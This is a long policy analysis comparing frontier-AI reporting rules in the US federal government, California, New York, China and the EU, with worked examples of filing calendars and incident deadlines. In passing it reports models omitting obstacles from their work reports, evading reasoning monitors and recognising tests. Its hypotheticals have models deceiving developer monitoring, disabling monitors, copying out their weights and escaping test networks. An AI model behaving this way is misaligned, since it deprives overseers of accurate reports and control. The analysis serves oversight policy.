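The government then showed that it could keep a model off the market without a licensing law. In June, it used export-control rules to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concerns that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone on June 12. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) reports that more than 100 approved US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26. On June 30, the government lifted the restrictions, except those on Mythos 5 for organizations outside the United States.

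Also on June 26, OpenAI said it was restricting the release of a new model at the administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the restricted rollout of the model, GPT-5.6, lasted two weeks. The agencies had not yet finished the framework, and De Mooy describes the process then as informal, with no published criteria or defined timelines.

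The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was complete, and staff went through it with selected companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that there were no plans to publish it. It was still unpublished on October 13, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

Public information about the framework's contents comes mostly from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national-security risks, but that a person familiar with the briefing said neither criterion was clearly defined. The framework appears to exclude models with downloadable weights, even though Chinese models of this kind are among those that most worry Washington. The government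 reportedly wants versions as close to launch-ready as possible and would keep them in high-security environments with detailed access logs.

The reported terms would also limit access to the model by the developer's own employees during the review. If the reports are accurate, the framework would restrict internal use, which the state laws only require developers to assess and report. Taking part would also disrupt research at a company that relies on its newest model for that work.

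Critics dispute that the scheme is voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Nolan that it amounted to a "de facto licensing regime". The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". The review is officially optional, but after June a developer has reason to doubt that it could safely decline.

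The agencies have some reason to keep the benchmark secret, since a published test is easier to train for and might reveal which attacks they fear most. That doesn't justify hiding the rules on who is covered. De Mooy accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle and points to export controls on encryption, where the government published the key lengths that triggered the rules but classified its methods of assessment. A similar public threshold for AI would let developers know in advance whether they face a review and let outsiders ask why a particular model had not had one.

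### China's assessment and registration before launch

China regulates public services built on AI models, whatever the model's size. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 15, 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilize the public. In practice, this covers most general chatbots. Research and internal use are exempt if the company doesn't offer the service to the public in China.

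The provider assesses its own service, or hires someone to do it, and applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The application includes the assessment report, the rules that workers followed when labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Provincial officials review the application and can test the service themselves before the national CAC makes the final decision. The CAC publishes lists of approved services. A company that builds on an approved model usually needs only a simpler local registration.

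TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, sets minimum pass rates for training data and model answers. Reviewers check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They also ask the model at least 1,000 questions covering 31 risks, including subversion of state power, discrimination and violations of privacy, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A national standard based on TC260-003 took effect in November 2025.

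Two further tests concern refusals. The model must refuse at least 285 of 300 questions that it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 15 of 300 that it should answer. The second group includes questions about China's political system and history, so a provider can't pass by building a model that avoids politics altogether.

China's process is stricter than the Western ones because officials can block a launch, but it mainly tests what a chatbot tells the public. The 2024 document urges providers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of these.

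### A worked example: GPT-6.2

On November 17, 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, which covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's framework grades dangerous abilities as High or Critical, the more serious grade. The table matches the card and related public evidence to California's four risk summaries, and shows what a Model Report on the same models would have to add.

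| California requires a summary of | Public evidence on GPT-6.2 | The AI Office would also receive |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Evaluations of biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement abilities | Full methods and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation |
| Results | Both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry; only Astra High for self-improvement | Risk estimates, safety margins and the case for release |
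| Outside evaluators' involvement | A separate report by a UK government institute | Available outside reports, and details of the evaluators' access and resources |
| Other steps under the framework | Sections on internal deployment, safeguards and threat modeling | All safety and security measures, their limits, and plans for the next six months |

The results come from passages of the card that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. They are much more informative than California's minimum. For example, the card reports that Astra is the first model OpenAI has released externally that reaches the company's High level for AI self-improvement.

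The passages also include unflattering findings. Both models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and it showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so a good score is less reassuring. The EU's random samples would help most here, because AI Office staff could look for such signs themselves instead of relying on OpenAI's description.

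Outside evidence can appear after the filing is due. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its hacking tests on December 1, two weeks after the card. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), both models solved Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the underlying models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them.

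A developer can satisfy California's requirement on outside evaluators much more briefly. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic writes that testing by the research group METR was consistent with Anthropic's view that risk from automated AI research is low. The sentence gives METR's overall conclusion but omits how much access METR had and how long it tested, which the EU requires providers to report. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the transparency of system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

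Each regulator would also hold evidence that the others lack. The AI Office would have OpenAI's unredacted case for releasing GPT-6.2 in Europe, while Cal OES would receive confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from OpenAI's internal use of the models. If the NSA ran its benchmark on GPT-6.2, the score could be classified, and the order doesn't require the agency to share it with the AI Office or Cal OES.

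## Reports due at regular intervals

A release report describes a model at the time of its release. The developer may later train the model further or give it new tools, and employees may already be using a stronger model that nobody outside the company has seen. Periodic filings are meant to keep regulators informed about both. They mostly cover internal use in California and New York, and models already on the market in the EU.

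### Quarterly summaries of internal use

Under SB 53, an unreleased model can be a frontier model, and catastrophic risk includes risk from developing, storing or using one. A large developer must therefore consider what an unreleased model could do inside the company, and its framework must address the risk that a model circumvents oversight there. The developer's quarterly summary to Cal OES covers any assessment of these risks.

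The quarterly summary is the only regular state filing that would cover models while they stay inside the company, and Anthropic's recent models show how much can happen before a release. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes a study by the research group METR of three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Employees who used the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Self-estimates are weak evidence, but test scores also point to faster progress. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including the recent internal models raises the estimated speed-up in Anthropic's progress from about 1.7 times to about 1.9.

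SB 53 doesn't prescribe the summary's contents or length. The duty covers "any" assessment, so it is also unclear whether a company that made none in a given quarter must file. The federal rule proposed in 2024 would have avoided this problem by requiring companies to confirm that they had nothing to report. A large developer that stopped assessing the risk from internal use would still risk a penalty for breaking its own framework, which must explain how it assesses that risk and reviews those assessments before using a model extensively inside the company.

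The developer can replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule" by notifying Cal OES in writing. It doesn't need permission, and the law doesn't define "reasonable". One company might file twice a year, while another might file before each new model goes into wide internal use. The second schedule could inform the state sooner than a quarterly summary would. Cal OES has no express power to reject a schedule it considers too slow, so the attorney general would probably have to sue and persuade a court that the schedule was unreasonable.

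In the text in AGORA, the legislature says it is keeping the summaries from the public because disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This concern is sensible if a summary describes, for example, which monitoring tools a model has learned to evade. It is a weaker reason to withhold aggregated figures, yet the annual report that Cal OES must produce covers only incidents.

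Cal OES must restrict access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports, but not the summaries. It also lets Cal OES share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and federal agencies, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries.

New York's matching duty begins on January 1, 2027, and differs in two main ways. A developer needs the state office's agreement to use a different schedule, and the office may share the summaries with other government bodies. The New York State Senate text also lets the office include anything it considers relevant to frontier model safety in its annual report, which could allow it to publish aggregated findings about internal use. The text also seems to contain a drafting error, because the public-records exemption refers to internal-use reports under section 1421, but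 the duty to send them is in section 1422. The legislature clearly meant to keep the summaries confidential, but someone requesting them could argue that the exemption, as worded, doesn't cover them.

### Yearly framework reviews

Both states require large developers to review their frameworks every year, but neither makes them publish the review. If a developer changes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it did the review. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* advises companies to start preparing for New York's version now. A framework written for California may need more work, because New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic. New York's office may also consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks.

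A company must publish a material change to its framework within 30 days after making it. Suppose a company drops a test from its framework on June 1, 2027 and releases a model without running that test on June 10. It can wait until July 1 to publish the change, three weeks after customers got the model. The transparency report due on June 10 must summarize the steps the company took under its framework, but it doesn't have to mention the dropped test.

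A developer can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, which is its main safety policy, and a "frontier compliance framework". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, cites the critic Nathan Calvin, who complains that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they manage internal risks but sets no minimum standard, so such a framework could be lawful. If the compliance framework is the only one Anthropic publishes under SB 53, breaking a promise found only in the scaling policy would not bring the same penalty.

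The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also sets a 12-month interval, counted from the date a signatory places a model on the EU market. The review must come sooner if the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework or the company's adherence to it. Examples include a planned change in how the company develops models, a serious incident or near miss that suggests the risks are unacceptable, and safeguards that are becoming less effective.

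The EU review is much more specific than its American counterparts. The company must judge whether its framework suits its current models and those it expects over the next 12 months. It must also list every failure to follow the framework since the last review, give the reasons, and plan remedies where future failures are likely. The company must send the AI Office the unredacted framework and any update within five business days of giving final approval. That rule doesn't explicitly include the review, so the AI Office may have to ask for the list of failures.

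### Model Report updates

The Code sets a shorter interval for Model Reports. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory must give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months on each of its most capable models on the market. The signatory must update the report sooner if something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. The Code gives five examples of what could do so, paired here with invented cases.

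| Ground for an earlier update | Invented case |
|---|---|
| A condition that the provider said would defeat its safety case has occurred | The case assumed that nobody could bypass a filter, and a user does |
| The model's abilities, tendencies or available tools change materially | The provider lets the model control a computer |
| Its use, or the systems that contain it, change materially | Banks start letting it approve payments |
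| A serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one | A competitor's similar model nearly escapes a test network |
| New evidence shows that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate | Researchers find that the model recognizes the provider's tests |

The provider has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete an update after learning of the grounds for it. If the provider is deliberately changing a model on the market, it must finish the new risk assessment and the update before customers get the change. The AI Office then receives the report within five business days of final approval, although the 15-day extension for release reports also applies to updates.

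The provider can skip the six-month update in three cases: if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed since the last report, if the provider will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model meets the Code's criteria for being at least as safe as one already assessed.

With these exceptions, the regular update mainly covers smaller changes, such as a series of minor new tools that together make a model more useful to an attacker. A material change already requires an early update, and an unchanged model needs none. A company that releases a more capable model every five months might never owe a regular update, since each model could be surpassed by the next before its six-month update was due. The rule does not cover unreleased models.

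### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's scaling policy commits it to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says each report should set out the threats, the evidence, the safeguards and a review of past decisions, and cover the overall risk even where Anthropic's models add little to the risk from competitors' models. Anthropic also says it will "work towards a practice of" seeking thorough outside review. The schedule is more a plan than a duty, because Anthropic can change the policy at any time.

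The second report came out on August 14, 2026. It has 186 pages and covers February to July, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers it relies on to limit chemical and biological misuse. It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had reached the top of its best tests.

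Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) publishes much of what a summary for Cal OES would contain. It assesses the unreleased Model 2 alongside Mythos 5 and has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use. Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed the misalignment assessment, and the report includes that review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that he was skeptical of these reports at first but now values them because Anthropic revealed a lot that it didn't have to, provided it isn't silently leaving out the worst.

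The report's discussion of automated research addressed whether that condition had been met. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic wrote that AI assistance had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace.

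A private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered a figure above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording wasn't false, since it matched the central estimate, but it gave readers a firm upper limit that Anthropic's own staff doubted.

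METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low. But it said those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research in Anthropic's policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' wider study, writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

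For its August claim, Anthropic had estimated how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's wider study instead compared the growth of the models' benchmark scores before and after October 2025. It found that the scores had since grown about 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The interval is too wide to tell whether the research speed-up in July was just below or just above two, which is a good reason not to have told the public that it was below two.

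*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's agreement with Anthropic let it reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR had weaker terms for an earlier review of the misalignment section of the same Anthropic report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

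Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied the day METR published, in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy. The post doesn't address the wording of the August report.

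Outside review gave the public a fuller account, but it took 83 days. By then Anthropic had finished training two more models.

### What governments must publish

State agencies have reporting duties of their own.

| Authority | Annual report | Start | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Anonymized, aggregated information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed | From January 1, 2027 | Legislature and governor |
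| California attorney general | Anonymized, aggregated information on whistleblower reports from employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents | From January 1, 2027 | Legislature and governor |
| California Department of Technology | Advice on updating the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer | By January 1, 2027 | Legislature |
| New York's office | Incident information like California's, other relevant developments and any recommended changes to the law | From January 1, 2028 | Governor and legislative leaders |

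Only the Department of Technology has a firm deadline. The other duties apply "beginning" on a date, so Cal OES could argue that a first report in the middle of 2027 was on time. Anonymity may limit what the reports contain, because even a short description might identify the company if Cal OES had reviewed only one incident. The agency must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

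The Department of Technology must consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. It must also align its advice with any definition in federal law, as far as that fits SB 53's purposes. If Congress adopted a different compute threshold, the department might therefore have to recommend it to California.

In a statement published with the Code, the experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter urged the Commission to review and update the chapter on a fixed cycle, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

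### A calendar for 2027

Suppose a private company called Larkspur is a large developer in both states and has signed the EU Code. It releases Model A on February 2, 2027, the smaller and less capable Model B on May 4, and the more capable Model C on October 5, each on the same day in the United States and the EU. It keeps the default three-month schedule for internal-use summaries and publishes a voluntary risk report every six months. On March 1, it completes a framework review for all three jurisdictions and approves a material change. After releasing Model A, it makes several small changes to the model's tools, none important enough to require an early update.

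| Month | Periodic filing and latest date | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| January | Disclosure statement, January 1 | New York's office |
| February | Voluntary risk report | The public |
| March | Updated framework, March 8 | AI Office |
| | Updated framework and justification, March 31 | The public |
| | Internal-use summary, March 31 | Cal OES and New York's office |
| April | None | |
| May | None | |
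| June | Internal-use summary, June 30 | Cal OES and New York's office |
| July | None | |
| August | Updated Model Report on Model A, August 2 | AI Office |
| | Voluntary risk report | The public |
| September | Internal-use summary, September 30 | Cal OES and New York's office |
| October | None | |
| November | None | |
| December | Internal-use summary, December 31 | Cal OES and New York's office |

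Larkspur makes 14 periodic filings, counting each state's copy of a summary separately. The public can read three of them, two of which are voluntary. The three releases also require separate reports, and a listed company would also file quarterly and annual securities reports.

Larkspur never has to provide a six-month update for Model B because Model A is more capable. It has to provide one for Model A in August because Model C will still be two months from release. It could skip that update if it planned to release Model C by the end of August. If an incident in May forced an early update, the six months would restart and the next regular update would be due in November. By then, the release of Model C would probably have made that update unnecessary.

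If Larkspur's staff start using Model C on July 1, that will be just too late for the June summary. Cal OES and New York's office may first read about the risks of this internal use on September 30, 91 days later and five days before customers get the model.

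## Incident reports and their deadlines

Incident reports are due to regulators much sooner than quarterly summaries, but a developer must file one only if an event meets a legal definition. California and New York share a definition, and it covers quite different events from the European one.

### Critical safety incidents

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act list the same four kinds of critical safety incident. For each kind, the table quotes the key words from the New York State Senate text and gives a hypothetical event that would probably not qualify.

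| Kind of incident | Decisive words | An event that probably falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to model weights, or theft or alteration of them | "results in death or bodily injury" | A spy copies the weights and injures nobody |
| Catastrophe | "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | An autonomous cyberattack destroys $50 million of data |
| Loss of control | "causing death or bodily injury" | An agent leaves its test network and reads another company's files |
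| Deception of the developer | "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | A model hides a shortcut that it took on a routine coding task |

Deception is the only type of incident that can be reportable before anyone is harmed. Theft and loss of control are reportable only if they cause physical harm, though the harm need not be serious. For example, a theft of model weights would be reportable if it resulted in one broken wrist.

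The definition of the catastrophe category does not make clear whether the harm itself has to reach the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. For example, if a model helped a terrorist make a pathogen that killed ten people before doctors contained it, the risk would have been catastrophic but the outcome would have fallen short of the threshold.

The deception category covers only models that use deceptive techniques "against the frontier developer" to try to subvert its controls or monitoring. Misleading a customer or an outside tester isn't enough, and an agent that breaks out of its test network without hiding anything may not have deceived anyone. The deception must also happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Without this exemption, developers would have to report their own successful tests, since they deliberately give models chances to deceive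 them. But the exemption is narrow enough that if a model tampers with its monitor during an ordinary test of its hacking skill, the event could be reportable, because the developer wasn't trying to elicit deception.

The hardest condition to apply is "materially increased" risk, because neither law gives a baseline. A developer that has already warned publicly that its models sometimes deceive their monitors could argue that a new case shows only the risk it had described. A regulator could answer that deception outside a test is stronger evidence of increased risk than deception during one.

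### The EU's serious incident

The EU defines a serious incident by the harm that results, not by how the model behaved. *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death, serious harm to a person's health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. One death is enough, so if a user kills himself after a chatbot encourages him, the provider may have to report it in Europe but not in California.

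This definition refers to AI systems, meaning finished products, so the Code of Practice adapts it to the models inside them. The European Commission's text of the Code also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, even if nobody is hurt. These include cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights, whether someone steals them or the model copies itself out. The spy case in the table would therefore require a report to the AI Office but not to either of the two states.

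If a model deceives its developer's monitoring but causes no harm, the deception isn't a serious incident under the Code. It is at most a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own. The AI Office learns of them when they trigger an early update to a Model Report, or when they appear as background in a report on an incident that did cause harm.

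The AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report incidents to national authorities. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* describes draft guidance that sets a general deadline of 15 days, shortened to 10 days for a possible death and two for a widespread infringement. The draft, from the European Commission (2025), expressly excludes the reporting duty for the most advanced models. If a hospital's diagnostic system runs on such a model and harms a patient, the system's provider and the model's provider could each owe a separate report.

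### When the state clocks start

California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York gives them 72 hours. Under its amended statute, the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), that period starts with either "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or the developer's "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

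Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) repeats both triggers, joined by the same "or." The statute doesn't specify which one controls when they fall on different days. A court would more likely count the deadline from the earlier date, though a developer might argue that it can choose the later one. Allowing that choice would make the reasonable-belief trigger nearly pointless, since a company usually has grounds to believe an incident has occurred before it formally determines that one has. The new office can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and could settle the question before it is litigated.

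In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. This authority could be the police or a public safety agency instead of the office that normally receives incident reports. The New York text makes the 72-hour rule "subject to" the emergency rule, but it is unclear whether the emergency notice replaces the ordinary report, so a cautious developer would send both.

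New York's form will require the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A developer could answer in four sentences. It would not have to identify a cause, list the people affected or explain how it will prevent a repeat. If it learns more later, it "may" file an amended report but would not have to.

### The Code's staged reports

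Signatories of the EU Code have between two and 15 days for a first report, depending on the result of the incident.

| Result of the model's involvement | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

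The deadline for reporting a power failure is shorter than the deadline for reporting a death, possibly because an attack on one power grid may be about to hit another and the authorities need warning. It can also take longer to establish that a model contributed to a death.

Each period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be well after it hears of the incident. Suppose hackers black out a city on January 11, 2027. The signatory reads about it the next day, but learns only on January 29 that the hackers used its model. Its report is due on January 31. The signatory doesn't need proof that the model caused the blackout, because suspecting this "with reasonable likelihood" is enough. The Code allows later reports only in exceptional circumstances.

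To reduce the advantage that such a clock gives inattentive companies, the Code requires signatories to review sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. Signatories must also make it easier for customers and other outsiders to report incidents. The two states require large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents, but don't prescribe where to look.

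The first report covers seven points, to the best of the signatory's knowledge:

- the start and end dates
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the material showing the model's involvement
- the company's response
- any action it recommends to the authorities

The signatory can leave the root-cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring, such as near misses, for a later report. Until the incident is resolved, the signatory must send an update at least every four weeks. A complete final report is due within 60 days of resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has taken corrective measures to repair the harm where possible and address the systemic risk.

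The signatory can combine several similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadlines for the first. It must keep its records for at least five years. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this doesn't prevent the AI Office from investigating what the report describes. The Commission has published a template for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

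### A worked example

Suppose a model deceives its developer's monitoring on March 1, 2027, and staff find the evidence on March 20. On March 24, a safety committee judges the event a critical safety incident. The table shows how the deadlines change depending on which of these events starts the reporting period.

| Clock starts with | 72 hours end | 15 days end |
|---|---|---|
| The deception, March 1 | March 4 | March 16 |
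| The discovery, March 20 | March 23 | April 4 |
| The committee's judgment, March 24 | March 27 | April 8 |

California counts from discovery, so its report is due on April 4. New York allows 72 hours, so its report is due on March 27 if the clock runs from the committee's judgment, but on March 23 if the evidence found on March 20 already supported a reasonable belief. If the laws counted from the deception, both deadlines would have passed before anyone at the company knew about it.

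March 20, 2027 is a Saturday. The deadline in Section 1422 is set in hours, with no exception for weekends, so on the stricter reading the developer would have little more than one working day to write its report.

In New York, when the reporting period starts depends on what the staff found. If they found a gap in the activity logs, they might need several days to work out whether the model had caused it and whether it raised the risk of a catastrophe. The period would probably not start until they had some grounds for both conclusions. If they found the model's own written plan to disable its monitor, waiting for the committee would be hard to justify. In California, the developer could try to argue similarly that it discovered a critical safety incident only when it recognized the event as one. That would move the deadline to April 8, but April 4 is the safer date.

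Automated monitoring makes it harder to determine when a company discovered an incident. For example, a monitoring program might flag the deception on March 12 without anyone reading the alert until March 20. If the alert counts as the company's discovery, California's deadline is March 27. If it also gave the company enough facts for a reasonable belief, New York's deadline is March 15. Neither law specifies whether an alert counts before anyone reads it. If unread alerts didn't count, companies would have an incentive not to read them.

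Under the EU Code, the deception alone would not trigger a reporting deadline. If the model had also copied its weights to an outside server and staff discovered that on March 20, the first report would be due on March 25. If the developer filed it that day, an update would be due by April 22. If the developer resolved the incident on May 10, the final report would be due by July 9.

### Whether short limits produce better reports

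New York's 72-hour limit will be familiar to companies that handle personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation introduced a 72-hour limit for notifying authorities of a data breach, and a 2022 US law on critical infrastructure sets the same limit for major cyber incidents, starting when a company reasonably believes one has occurred. That law allows only 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. Listed US companies have four business days to tell investors about a cyber incident once they decide it is material. California's 15-day limit is slow by comparison and closer to the limits for notifying victims, such as the 60 days that US health-privacy rules allow.

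There is little direct evidence that shorter deadlines produce better reports. AI incident reports are confidential, and the first public summaries are not due until 2027, so there is almost nothing to compare. Any argument about deadlines therefore has to rest mostly on the reports' purpose.

A fast report is most useful when other people can still act on it. If an agent has broken into one company's network by a method that works elsewhere, a warning after three days protects more networks than a warning after 15. Even three days may be slow. Participants at a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may develop faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Incident reports can't replace controls that stop an agent immediately, but they can help the developers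 of similar models.

A fast report is less useful for learning why something happened. Early accounts are often incomplete, and a company short of time may have its best engineers writing to regulators while the incident continues. It may also report anything that looks odd, just to be safe. Staged reporting avoids most of this conflict because the first report can be quick and the later ones thorough. New York requires a fast first report but no later ones, which seems a worse flaw than either state's choice of time limit.

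The quality of a report also depends on what the company recorded before the incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that evidence of what led up to an incident is often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a provider notices. A developer that deletes its agents' logs after a week can't reconstruct a deception discovered 19 days after it took place, whether it has three days to report or 60.

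### The federal demand for disclosure

The Trump administration has demanded incident reports, though it does not yet have a law that specifically requires frontier developers to provide them. In October 2026, the White House demanded immediate disclosure after Anthropic reported incidents involving government systems. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) describes this as a more active stance. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that an incident in which a model under test submitted visa applications prompted the first "action" of the president's new AI task force.

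Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. "Super intelligence", or SI, is his administration's name for AI in general. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force told developers "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The force has 120 days to send recommendations to the president. If that period began on October 4, it would end on February 1, 2027.

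Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, made incident reporting a central priority. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he describes plans for a timely and comprehensive process for companies and agencies to identify harms and coordinate their responses. He was still considering mandatory reporting on October 17, more than a week after the White House made its demand. This suggests that the demand rested more on political pressure than on a reporting statute. That pressure is considerable, because the government showed in June that it could use export controls to take a company's models off the market.

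A demand for immediate disclosure also omits most of what a company needs to know to comply: which events count, which office to tell, how much detail to give and what happens if it is late. Developers signed a White House accord in late September that Trump called "morally binding". Six of them later agreed on dates for putting it into effect, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Those dates cover internal controls, auditors and board reviews, but not incident reporting.

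### Control incidents and near misses

Federal agencies have supplied some of the missing definitions in voluntary guidance. NIST, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) on October 16. NIST's contribution came from its AI testing center, CAISI, now renamed CAISSI. The guidance is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

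Its main term is a control incident, in which an agent "takes significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits or the controls that ensure human oversight. The incident may happen during development, testing or use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

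An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an agent empties a company's bank account because it misjudged its task, that is a control incident, but if it was obeying an instruction that a criminal had hidden in a web page, the agencies treat the action as instructed, and the event is an ordinary security failure. This distinction helps investigators separate flaws in a model's judgment from weaknesses that attackers exploit, but it may be hard to draw in the first hours, when nobody knows why the agent acted.

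The agencies also distinguish control incidents from cybersecurity incidents. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers. An agent that moves factory machinery or makes a payment without permission could cause a control incident but not a cybersecurity incident.

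The definition is far broader than California's and New York's because it doesn't require injury, deception or a link to catastrophe. The word "significant" limits its scope, but the agencies have left a system for scoring severity to future work.

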